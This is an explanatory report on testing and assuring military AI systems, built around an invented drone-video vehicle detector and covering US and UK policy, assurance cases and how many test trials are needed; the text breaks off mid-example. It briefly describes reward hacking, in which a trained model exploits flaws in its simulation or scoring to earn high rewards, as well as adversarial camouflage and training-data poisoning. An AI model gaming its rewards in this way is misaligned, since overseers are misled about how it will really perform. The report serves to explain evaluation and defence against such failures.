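# Verification and Assurance of Military AI Systems: Red-Teaming, Interpretability and System-Level Testing

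## What military AI assurance covers and who carries it out

Assurance of military AI means building justified confidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Armed forces need that confidence before they field a system, and they have to renew it afterwards because a software update, unfamiliar terrain or a change in enemy tactics can make earlier test results less reliable. Assurance draws on engineering testing, statistics, computer security and the study of how people use machines. *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a booklet from the UK government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, states explicitly that assurance is not a promise of trustworthiness or complete safety. It advises testers to look for failures, because a team that finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough.

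### An invented detector

In the hypothetical system used as an example below, a small drone films an area and sends the video to a ground station. A trained image model at the station, called the detector, draws a box around every vehicle it classes as armoured. A human operator reviews each box and decides what to do. The detector cannot steer the drone or fire a weapon.

Its developer declares an operating envelope, the conditions and tasks for which it claims the system works: daylight, no snow or fog, flight between 200 and 600 metres, and the farmland and villages of one region. Only inside that envelope does the developer claim that the detector finds at least 90% of armoured vehicles and marks at most 1% of civilian vehicles as armoured. Both rates are calculated per vehicle, not per frame of video.

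Engineers call the first figure recall, or probability of detection, and the second the false-positive rate. An operator cannot judge from these two figures alone how far to trust a given box, because that also depends on the proportion of vehicles in the area that are armoured. Suppose the detector performs exactly at its limits over an area with 1,000 civilian vehicles and 20 armoured ones. It boxes 18 of the armoured vehicles and 10 of the civilian ones, so 10 boxes in 28 are wrong. If the same area held 200 armoured vehicles, the same detector would box 180 of them and 10 civilian ones, so only one box in 19 would be wrong.

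### Why learned systems are hard to assure

The detector learned what an armoured vehicle looks like from examples rather than from human-written rules. The US Department of Defense (DoD) draws the same distinction in guidance for its own test teams. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes AI that follows human-written rules as "just software", to which standard software testing applies, while machine learning needs new testing methods. Developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and this process adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs improve. An image model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a language model billions, and most have no plain meaning in terms of the task. A tester therefore cannot work out how the detector will behave by reading its parameters, as an engineer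 might by reading the rules in a program.

That shifts the burden to testing, which presents a second difficulty. A conventional test plan samples a few points (for example, flights at 200, 400 and 600 metres, each at two sun angles) and interpolates between them, which assumes that performance changes smoothly. For aircraft the assumption mostly holds, and testers know from physics that it fails near the speed of sound. Similarly, research on human conversation shows that voice links become sharply harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most learned models, DoD knows of no theory that would predict where such sharp changes occur. Poor performance may be scattered throughout the conditions of interest, not only at their edges. The detector could pass at 200 and 400 metres but fail at 310 over one pattern of ploughed field. DoD concludes that conventional test designs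 tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are, and to miss their worst behaviour.

Averages hide the same problem. A recall of 90% may mean 95% on nine-tenths of the armoured vehicles and 45% on the rest. If the rest are all parked under trees, a unit fighting in woodland will get much worse performance than the test summary reports. DoD therefore expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods.

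This can be overstated, because a fixed model given exactly the same input will normally return the same output (a chat assistant that samples its wording at random is an exception). But testers usually cannot recreate the input. No two flights produce the same pixels, and in a brittle model a very small difference in input can produce a sharply different output. The guidebook is also a statement of the test community's consensus, not an experimental result, and DoD expects to revise it.

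Models can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, because their competence depends on how well their training examples cover the place where they will work. Unlike a radio that goes dead, a model can fail without its user noticing. A detector trained on summer imagery and flown over snow may keep drawing boxes, or draw none, with nothing on the screen to show that its results are no longer reliable.

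An enemy makes these problems worse by deliberately looking for inputs that cause failures. If one paint scheme in a thousand fools an image detector, a test on randomly chosen vehicles will show a failure rate of about 0.1%, but an enemy who discovers that scheme can paint it on every vehicle. Camouflage or stuck-on patterns that wouldn't confuse a person can fool an image model, and someone with access to the training data can corrupt it in ways that developers overlook.

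### Four kinds of system, by what can go wrong

Military AI systems vary too much to test in one way. It is useful to group them by which failures matter and by how easily a tester can tell a correct result from an incorrect one. Testers call the standard or procedure they use to tell the two apart a test oracle.

Target recognition, the category that includes the detector, has the simplest failures to describe. The system either misses something or marks the wrong thing. The oracle is also fairly good, since people can establish what each vehicle really was and compare that with the system's output. A missed vehicle may lead to the deaths of people in the unit that meets it, and a wrong mark may lead to the deaths of people in a civilian lorry if the operator accepts it too readily.

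Each action an autonomous vehicle takes changes the situation in which it takes the next, so a small error of perception can grow into a collision, a loss of the aircraft or a flight into the wrong area, perhaps while the radio link is down. In a recent example of autonomous flight, Near Earth Autonomy, a US company, flew a converted Black Hawk helicopter in Tennessee on 19 November 2026. According to the company's account in Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026), the aircraft avoided obstacles, followed terrain at 300 feet and obeyed hold commands from operators more than 45 nautical miles away. The account shows that these tasks are possible, but it gives no failure rates. Near Earth describes its pilot software as deterministic, and autonomy does not require AI. In DoD's usage, autonomy means delegating a task to a machine,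 and AI is one way to carry out the task. Designers who train a vehicle by rewarding good outcomes in simulation face a further failure called reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the simulation or the scoring, collects high rewards, and then performs badly in the field.

Language-model assistants mostly produce text. DoD introduced its own platform for them, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and the first model on it was Google's Gemini, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Typical failures are a fluent but false statement, a summary that omits an important caveat, or a disclosure to someone who should not have the information. The oracle is weak, because a long report has many acceptable summaries and even more unacceptable ones. The envelope is also hard to define, because staff can type any request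 and the models can do things their developers never trained them to do. Testers therefore have to find out which unplanned tasks the assistant is unreliable for, as well as how well it does the planned ones. In February 2025 DoD described the testing of generative AI as a discipline still in its infancy.

Agents for command and control pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and often memory. Through its Agent Network project, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), DoD's central AI office, aims to embed agents in systems such as the Maven Smart System. Palantir built Maven, which the Pentagon regards as its flagship software for command and control and for combining intelligence, as Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). CDAO launched Agent Network with US Indo-Pacific Command and planned to deploy the first targeting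 agents within a year.

The danger with agents lies in the sequence of actions. An agent might collect the detector's boxes, discard those that conflict with older reports, send a drone back for a second look and then rank the results for a staff officer. Each step might look reasonable on its own, yet a wrong box can reach the officer as the third line of a target list, without the doubt that an operator watching the video would have felt. The agent can also use a tool that nobody meant it to use. A tester has to judge whole courses of action, and two competent officers may disagree about which course was right.

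### From requirement to service

Verification checks that a system meets its stated specification, and validation checks that a system which does so also serves its real purpose. The detector could pass verification with a recall of 92% and still fail validation if the boxes appear so late that the drone has moved on before the operator can look.

Both words have narrower meanings in related documents, which causes confusion. The glossary in DoD's guidebook applies them to models, simulations and data, where validation concerns how accurately a simulation represents the real world. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the examples they hold back during training to tune the model, so a contractor who reports good validation results may mean only that tuning went well.

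Developmental testing is done while a system is being built, to find faults and check technical requirements. Operational testing puts a production-like system in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions. For cybersecurity, those conditions can extend beyond the operators: a DoD (2023) briefing on the department's general test instruction also counted maintainers, network defenders, help desks, training and connected systems as possible parts of the test. Assurance spans all of these activities and usually produces an assurance case, which is a set of claims with arguments linking them to evidence.

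| Stage | Work | The detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Users and the programme office state what the system must do, and where | 90% found, 1% wrongly marked, inside the declared envelope |
| Development | Developmental testing and most verification | Recall on video that the training process never used |
| Before fielding | Operational testing and most validation | Drone crews' decisions in a field exercise, with and without the boxes |
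| Fielding decision | A responsible official weighs the evidence and the remaining risk | Approval for daylight use only, perhaps |
| Service | Monitoring, and new tests after changes | A new camera, the first winter, repainted enemy vehicles |

Few programmes go through the stages in this table once and in order. Developers often retrain models, and some models keep learning in use, so programmes repeatedly return to earlier stages. In response, DoD has recast developmental testing as a continuum that starts before a formal programme exists and continues after fielding. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also keeps the older purpose, presenting good developmental testing as preparation for success in operational testing.

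DoD Directive 3000.09 requires two additional reviews for autonomous weapons, one before formal development and another before fielding. The first already includes the test plans. DoD defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The detector falls outside this definition because a person decides what to do about each box. Only testing with operators can establish how real that decision is under time pressure.

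### Who does the work

In the United States, the programme office that buys a system also manages its development and plans its testing. The developmental test office, formally Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, writes the guidance for the early stages and supports some programmes directly. It is part of the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff DoD cut in 2025, is outside that chain. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the director as the Secretary's senior adviser on operational testing and on live-fire testing, which examines how systems and weapons perform under real attack. The director's office issued Manual 5000.101 specifically for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and it took effect in December 2024 (DoD, 2024).

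CDAO both supplies AI and advises on how to test it. CDAO (2024) published frameworks for testing at four levels: the model alone, the model with its human users, the model inside a larger system, and the complete system in operations. DoD formed the office in late 2021 from several data and AI bodies, and it reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when DoD moved it under Research and Engineering. Some analysts feared that the move would give AI work less prominence. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting deputy head, told Federal News Network that the change had let the office work faster. For assurance, the more important effect is that the office that has to deliver AI quickly and the office that guides its developmental testing now answer to the same under secretary. This won't necessarily bias anyone's findings, but it makes the operational test director's separate reporting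 line to the Secretary matter more.

In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". DoD renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to the department's release as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new term covers the same technologies, and existing programmes continue. The office's website has become less informative and now names only two leaders. Spokespeople would not tell Vincent who now directs the Maven programme.

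"Department of War" is a secondary title based on an executive order of September 2025, and a formal change needs an act of Congress. The House passed a defence bill containing the change by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, as Freking reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (2026), but Congress had not finished the bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Department of Defense therefore remains the legal name, and this report uses it. The report also uses CDAO's older name, under which the office published its test guidance, except when describing what the office did after the renaming.

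The United Kingdom's central document is the Ministry of Defence (MoD) directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which turns five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022 into more detailed policy. Each major organisation within the ministry has since appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This gives each organisation a named person to hold to account, but these officers still rely on testers and engineers to produce evidence, such as measurements of a detector's recall.

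NATO contributes common principles and standards, under an AI strategy that the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024. Its members own most of the equipment their forces bring, and national authorities test and accept it. A British operator in a NATO operation might therefore receive detections from an American system that American officials tested for use by American crews.

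## Stating what must be shown before testing begins

When DoD announced Agent Network in June 2026, it committed to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" of the new agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) quotes the announcement as an example of a commitment that needs supporting evidence. Hardly any test result could contradict this commitment as worded. A programme could run a hundred tests, do badly in half of them and still have tested rigorously. Before testing starts, the programme therefore has to replace the promise with claims that a bad result would refute.

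### From a promise to a testable claim

Suppose the detector's developer similarly promises a rigorously tested aid to reconnaissance. Reconnaissance could mean mapping a road, counting lorries at a depot or warning an advancing company about tanks ahead, and a detector might be good at counting lorries but useless for warnings. So the team begins by defining the mission. Here the users want the warning, and it must come early enough for the company to halt or change its route. A recall of 90% does not show that the detector meets this time requirement.

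The team then declares the operating envelope, whose boundaries must be ones a crew can check. A crew can look up whether the sun is at least ten degrees above the horizon, whereas "daylight" is ambiguous at dusk. Height limits need a reference point, because 600 metres above sea level may be only 200 metres above a hillside. Some of the most important limits are things users rarely think of as conditions, such as the camera model, the software version, the quality of the video link and the amount of tree cover. A wider envelope gives the unit more freedom but requires more testing, because the evidence has to hold across the whole envelope.

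The team should next list the hazards, which are the ways the system could contribute to harm. The obvious ones are a missed tank and a wrongly marked lorry. Others are a box that appears too late, so many boxes that the operator stops reading them, and a detector that keeps drawing boxes in fog just as it does in clear weather. DoD's definition of failure for weapon systems can help the team find more, because it covers not only malfunctions but also human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. For each hazard, the team should write a claim, change the design or record openly that it accepts the risk.

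Measures and thresholds follow from the mission and the hazards, so the figure of 90% needs a reason. A detector that finds 90% of armoured vehicles could save lives if experienced crews find only 70% without help, but it could do harm if they already find 95% and the detector makes them look less carefully. The limit on wrong marks should depend on how many boxes a crew can check in a minute. For the warning mission, the team might also require a box to appear within five seconds of the vehicle entering the picture, and recall to reach 80% even in the worst of the listed conditions.

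Finally, somebody has to accept the remaining risk, and it shouldn't be the tester. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. They separate both from the decision to field the system, which also takes into account operational need, cost and schedule. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes that decision. It helps to name the person before testing begins, because an official who will have to sign for the detector has good reason to ask whether the plan includes flights over woodland while they are still easy to add.

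### Deciding what counts as a correct result

A claim that a system's results are correct is no more reliable than the test oracle used to check them. Testers often have no independent and practical way to establish the right answer, which is known as the test oracle problem.

This can distort a result even for the detector, whose oracle is fairly good. Suppose 100 armoured vehicles are in the test area, and 20 of them are hidden so well under trees and netting that the people labelling the video miss them. The detector boxes 74 of the other 80 and none of the hidden ones. Scored against the labels, its recall is 74 out of 80, or 92.5%, and it passes. Satellite trackers on the vehicles would show that it found 74 out of 100. Trackers are the better oracle for this claim, but they cost more, and testers can fit them only to vehicles they control.

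The tester also needs a rule for matching the detector's outputs to the ground truth. A vehicle may stay in view for several hundred frames of video. If a box on a single frame counts as finding it, recall will look high, even though no operator could have noticed the box. Requiring a steady box for two seconds gives a lower figure that is closer to what the crew experiences. Two laboratories using different rules can therefore report different recall for the same detector on the same video without either making a mistake.

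Testers can use metamorphic testing when they don't know the right answer. They change an input and check whether the output changes as it should. If they mirror an image, the boxes that a detector draws around vehicles should be mirrored too, and if they brighten it slightly, the detector should still find the same tank. A failure reveals a fault, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the detector is correct, because a detector that always misses a certain vehicle will also miss it in the mirrored image. For a language-model assistant, testers can list the facts a summary must include and the errors it must avoid, then have two officers grade each summary separately. If the officers often disagree, a small difference in score between two versions of the assistant is weak evidence that one is better.

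Vague policy can also leave a tester without an oracle. DoD Directive 3000.09 defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. One tester could score a hit on a lone tank as correct and another as an unintended engagement.

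### Building the assurance case

An assurance case has three parts: claims, evidence and an argument. The claims are what must hold for the system to be acceptable in its intended use. The evidence is what testers and others have observed that bears on those claims. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence gathered under particular test conditions supports a claim about the system in the field. Richard and colleagues point out that confidence in a claim has no basis without evidence, and that evidence gathered without claims comes from unfocused testing that satisfies a process but doesn't inform anyone's judgement.

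The top claim might be that the detector, inside its declared envelope, is acceptable as an aid to trained drone crews who warn a company about armoured vehicles. Four narrower claims support this claim.

| Claim, inside the envelope unless stated | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 90% of armoured vehicles and marks at most 1% of civilian ones | Flights over vehicles fitted with trackers | Either rate misses its limit |
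| It finds at least 80% in every listed condition, including under trees | The same flights, sorted by conditions chosen in advance | Any one condition falls below 80% |
| Crews with the boxes give timely warnings more often than crews without them, and no more false ones | A field exercise with both kinds of crew | No improvement, or more false warnings about civilian vehicles |
| Crews stop relying on the boxes when the drone leaves the envelope | Exercise flights that run into dusk or fog | Crews continue to trust the boxes |

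Testing can't include camouflage that the enemy may later develop specifically to defeat this detector. The case should state this gap plainly instead of stretching the second claim to cover it. Richard and colleagues suggest governing this kind of uncertainty with defined expiry conditions and an assigned owner. Here the approval might lapse after six months, or as soon as a unit reports an unfamiliar paint scheme, and one named officer would be responsible for acting on such reports.

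The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose the claim is that the detector finds at least 90% of tracked vehicles in service. Testers fly the drone over tracked vehicles and measure a recall of 93% on the recordings from its memory card. In service, though, the ground station receives video that the radio link has compressed, which removes some of the fine detail the model depended on. Recall in the field might be 70%. The 93% would still be an accurate measurement, but the claim would be false. The flaw would be in the argument, which relied on the unstated assumption that live video looks like the recordings.

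A reviewer can search for such assumptions systematically. Richard and colleagues note that evidence always comes from a particular test article, set of conditions, sample of points and choice of measures, and that it supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches operational reality. For the detector, a reviewer would ask whether the fielded software and video are the same as those tested, whether the flights included the places where an enemy would park, and whether the measured recall reflects what a crew can use. With agents, several of these matches become less certain at once.

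### How a passing result can mislead

A system can pass when it shouldn't, without anyone falsifying data, if the team settles the threshold or the envelope after seeing the results. Suppose a detector finds 172 of 200 armoured vehicles, a recall of 86%. Someone notices that it found only 8 of the 20 vehicles parked under trees, and proposes that woodland was never part of the envelope. Without those 20, the score becomes 164 out of 180, or 91%, and the detector passes. Narrowing an envelope after a failure can be the right decision. But the team chose this boundary because it improved the score, so it needs fresh flights to confirm the result, and the unit has to know that the detector is unreliable in woodland.

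An envelope can also be accurate and well tested but narrower than the way people use the system. If the envelope covers only daylight, a test report might correctly state that a detector finds 90% of armoured vehicles. But if 30% of the drone's flights take place at dusk, where the detector finds only 60%, it will find about 81% overall, assuming that crews meet armoured vehicles equally often at both times. Comparing the draft envelope with the unit's past flight logs would reveal the mismatch before anyone spends money on testing.

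A measure can be precise and have almost nothing to do with the mission. If armoured vehicles appear in only 1% of video frames, software that never reports one is right about 99% of frames, and a contractor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for a product that would never warn the company of a vehicle.

### What the rules require

DoD Directive 3000.09 is binding within the department. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), to give the directive its title, verification, validation and realistic testing must provide "sufficient confidence" on three points:

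- The weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an adaptive enemy who takes countermeasures.
- It completes engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator for more input.
- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

In the third requirement, DoD defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. This does not require the lowest possible risk. Testing must include repeated cyber tests and an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the system on new data. These duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they are acquired. Combatant commanders must use the weapons consistently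 with their design and testing, so using them outside the conditions they were tested in is a compliance issue as well as imprudent.

Autonomous weapons that need senior review are reviewed twice, and the second review requires more proof. Before formal development, reviewers check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets and that adequate test plans exist. Before fielding, they check what testing has demonstrated, whether monitoring is in place and whether lawyers have completed their review. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

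The directive contains no numerical thresholds, so it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient or how many unintended engagements are acceptable. It assigns senior officials to oversee the development of metrics, minimum thresholds and testable requirements. A programme therefore has to set its own figures, and compliance means little if those figures are weak.

How the directive treats a detector also depends on what the software is connected to, even if the model and its recall stay the same. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the detector on its unarmed drone. If the US Army used the same detector to cue targets to a weapon's operator, it would become part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the testing duties would apply. A weapon that fired at whatever the detector marked would be autonomous, because DoD does not treat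 a general class of targets, such as armoured vehicles, as a specific group selected by an operator.

These requirements may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision and asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new text compressed testing. The deadline passed on 3 September, but in early December the January 2023 version still appeared to be the latest one available to the public.

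The February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is advisory. DoD wrote it for government test teams, on the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It advises teams to join development early, to supplement physical tests with formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system), and to use test measurements to shape both the system and the plan for using it. It also sets a higher standard for requirements. Each should be testable in principle, and a team should be able to build a viable test programme around it. A claim that the detector works in all weather would meet only the first condition, since no programme can test it in every kind of weather. DoD left a fuller treatment of generative AI, risk management and safety engineering to later editions, so this one offers limited help to a team listing the hazards of a language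 assistant.

DoD's 2021 memo on responsible AI is weaker than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office review of the department's AI projects, describes it in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) as a memo that DoD has signalled people should implement, not a department instruction. The memo's tenets evolved from older ethical principles that do bind weapons programmes, because Directive 3000.09 incorporates them. One of these principles, reliability, calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout the system's life, which is close to requiring an operating envelope.

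The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936 Part 1, is a directive with a wider scope. It covers digital systems as well as robotic and autonomous ones, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*. It would apply to a British detector on an unarmed drone and to an assistant that only writes summaries. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, a catalogue entry still awaiting a second editor's review, lists the core obligations as compliance with national and international law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The entry classes the directive's material on safety, security and assurance as guidance. The ministry also requires suitably qualified and experienced staff who understand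 a system's behaviour and limits, according to *Principles into Practice*, a British teaching resource on military ethics.

Testers cannot show that a system falls short of a principle such as reliability until someone sets a measure, a threshold and a set of conditions for it. The *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, a guide from the UK's Defence AI Centre, gives suppliers some idea of what the ministry expects. It follows a system through its life cycle and, according to Burges Salmon, indicates how developers should design, evidence and assure AI in practice. In the cover note to Part 1 of JSP 936, the ministry accepts a duty to assure Parliament, the public, and its own leaders and staff that it adopts AI safely and responsibly. But *Supporting Resources*, a page from a teaching project, lists Part 2, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, as unavailable to the general public.

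## Testing the model on data and choosing how many trials are enough

Testers can examine the detector's model apart from the drone, the radio link and the crew. They feed it recorded video, compare its boxes with what was on the ground and count the errors. This costs little next to a field exercise, and a team can repeat it overnight on a new version of the software. It provides evidence about recall and wrong marks, but not about whether a crew acts on a box in time. On some systems the government cannot query the model separately. For these, DoD advises testers to design whole-system tests around the typical failures of learned models, such as a sharp reaction to a small change in input.

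### Test data the developer has not used

A model may score well on its training images because it has in effect memorised them, so testers need images that were not used in training. Developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing. DoD describes dividing that share into one set for the developer and one or more for outside test organisations, and considers it best practice for professional testers to help split the data.

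Video data is easy to split badly. Suppose the developer shuffles all the frames from 100 flights and sets aside every fifth one for testing. Almost every test frame has a near-duplicate in the training data, filmed a fraction of a second earlier, so the score mostly measures memorization. Setting aside 20 whole flights avoids this. Keeping some villages and some individual vehicles out of training is stricter, and closer to what the detector will face in service.

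Test data also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the developer tries 20 versions of the model on the same test set and submits the best one, part of its score is luck. The outside organisation should therefore keep its own test set away from the developer until the final version is ready.

Even a well-guarded test set has the same gaps as the collection it came from. If nobody filmed armoured vehicles under trees, the test won't show that the detector misses them there. Too many training examples of one object can also cause errors. DoD calls it "giraffing" when a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes reports giraffes in pictures that have none. A detector trained mainly on film of tank ranges could likewise find tanks in empty fields.

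CDAO supports this work through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that develops shared software, much of it open source, for testing AI models across DoD. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* says JATIC was created because separate programmes had been building their own test tools, with little assurance that these were mature or would work together. Kitware is a software company that builds some of the JATIC tools, so it has an interest in making this case. However, *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation*, by Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a similar problem, that many test tools already existed but were difficult to integrate.

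One JATIC tool, DataEval, examines the data before anyone tests a model on it. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists its functions, and each has an obvious use for the detector:

- Cleaning removes duplicates, outliers and poor images, including the near-identical frames that inflate a score.
- Bias detection looks for correlations that a model could exploit as a shortcut. If every tank in the collection stands on mud, the model may have learned to recognise mud.
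- Feasibility analysis estimates the error that no model could avoid on that data. At 600 metres, some armoured carriers and farm machines may cover too few pixels for anyone to tell apart.
- Shift detection compares operational data with the training data.

Labels need checking as well. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists RealLabel, which uses a model's outputs to find probable labelling errors, and Terminus, which splits a dataset without skewing its subgroups. CDAO also offered a ready-made platform, RAVEN, for organisations without their own machine-learning infrastructure, but none of these tools can fill gaps in the footage collected.

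### Covering the envelope

The detector's envelope contains more combinations of conditions than a programme can test thoroughly. For example, dividing it into four height bands, three sun angles, four kinds of terrain and three levels of tree cover gives 144 combinations. Even if the detector finds every vehicle, the team needs 14 armoured vehicles to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80% in one combination (the calculation appears below), and 2,016 to show it in each of the 144.

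A programme can therefore merge conditions that experience suggests are alike, then fly most of its tests in the conditions where crews will fly most often or where a miss would do the most harm. The test data will then have a different mix of conditions from ordinary flying, so a simple average would be misleading. If half the test vehicles stand in woodland but only a tenth of those encountered in service do, the team should report the woodland results separately and give them a weight of one tenth in the overall average.

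Simulation can fill some of the gaps. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers whose advice DoD cites, recommends exploring thousands of simulated cases and then running live tests to check that simulated and real behaviour match in the difficult ones. Artificial images pose a particular risk because a model may rely on details that no person would notice. Testers can compare the main patterns of variation in real and artificial images, and a large difference is a warning sign. A close match is less informative, because developers and operators usually don't know in advance which details the model will use.

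### Fixing the threshold and the measures

Image detectors normally attach a confidence score to each possible vehicle and draw a box only when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more tanks but also mislabels more lorries as tanks. Engineers show this trade-off with a ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate.

Suppose a detector finds 94% of armoured vehicles and wrongly marks 2.5% of civilian ones at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, the figures are 88% and 0.8%. A brochure could list 94% recall and a 0.8% false-mark rate. Both figures would be real measurements, but neither threshold achieves both. The team should fix the threshold before the test and report every figure at that setting.

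Some reports merge the results into one number, such as the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the proportion of the detector's marks that are right. DoD points out that this score treats the two as equally important, though they are not in most real missions. A company advancing towards possible tanks may accept several false warnings to avoid one miss, whereas a crew with two minutes to check 40 marks may not.

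### How many vehicles are enough

Suppose the detector's true false-mark rate is p. It handles one civilian vehicle correctly with probability 1 − p, and it handles n independent vehicles correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants a perfect result to be improbable if the detector is really as bad as p, with a chance of no more than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of vehicles needed:

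n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so the tester needs 299 civilian vehicles with no wrong marks. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs about 2,995. As a shortcut, n is roughly 3 divided by p, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many vehicles.

The 95% confidence level means that a detector with a false-mark rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of having a rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how many bad detectors developers submit.

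The zero-failure test uses the fewest vehicles, but good systems often fail it. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake among 299 vehicles. Allowing a mistake or two makes such a detector more likely to pass but requires a larger test.

| Wrong marks allowed | Vehicles needed to show a rate below 1% | Vehicles needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.5% passes the 1% test |
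|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 | 39% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it plans for no mistakes, sees one at vehicle 250 and then extends the test to 473 vehicles, a bad detector has two chances to pass, and the overall risk of wrongly accepting it rises above 5%.

Recall needs different treatment, because a detector claimed to find 90% of armoured vehicles will still miss some. Testers can use a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in a limited sample. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. If the detector finds 184 of 200 armoured vehicles, its measured recall is 92%, but the interval runs from about 87% to 95%, so its true recall could be below the claimed 90%. If it finds 920 of 1,000, the measured recall is the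 same, but the interval narrows to between 90.2% and 93.5%, entirely above the claimed 90%.

Few test ranges have 1,000 armoured vehicles, so testers will film the same few dozen repeatedly. They then need to work out how much evidence each repetition adds.

### Why video frames are not independent trials

A single flight can yield thousands of frames, but they are not independent trials, because they share the same light and haze and often show the same vehicle. If the detector misses a tank in one frame because its turret lies in shadow, it will probably miss it in the next frame too.

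Statisticians measure this resemblance with the correlation r between results within a flight. It is 0 when the result on one frame does not help predict the results on the others in its flight, and 1 when all frames in a flight succeed or fail together. If each flight contributes m frames, the effective sample size is the total number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1)r.

If a test set has 3,000 frames, 100 from each of 30 flights, and the correlation between frames from the same flight is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8. The test set is then equivalent to 3,000 / 20.8, or about 144, independent frames. With a measured recall of 92% per frame, a tester who ignored the clustering would report a margin of about ±1 percentage point. The correct margin is about ±4.4 points, which is too wide to show that recall is at least 90%.

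Longer flights would barely help, because the effective sample from those 30 flights cannot exceed 30 divided by 0.2, or 150, however many frames the team extracts. Spreading the same 3,000 frames over 60 flights raises the effective sample to about 278. Money for testing is therefore better spent on more flights, on different days and over different ground, than on more hours of video from each flight.

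The detector's claims are per vehicle because counting vehicles instead of frames removes much of the problem, though not all of it. Three hundred lorries from ten flights, 30 on each, provide only as much evidence as about 44 independent ones if the correlation between lorries on the same flight is 0.2. Under the zero-failure rule, the team could then claim a false-mark rate below about 7%, not 1%. The team can't estimate the correlation from a test without errors, because there are no failures to compare, so it has to assume a value from earlier tests and say so in the assurance case.

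### What a mark is worth when armoured vehicles are rare

Even when ample evidence shows that a detector meets both claims made for it, most of the boxes it draws can be wrong. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,020 vehicles were armoured, and 18 of the detector's 28 boxes were right. Now suppose that only 1 vehicle in 200 is armoured, which might be realistic for a rear area with busy roads.

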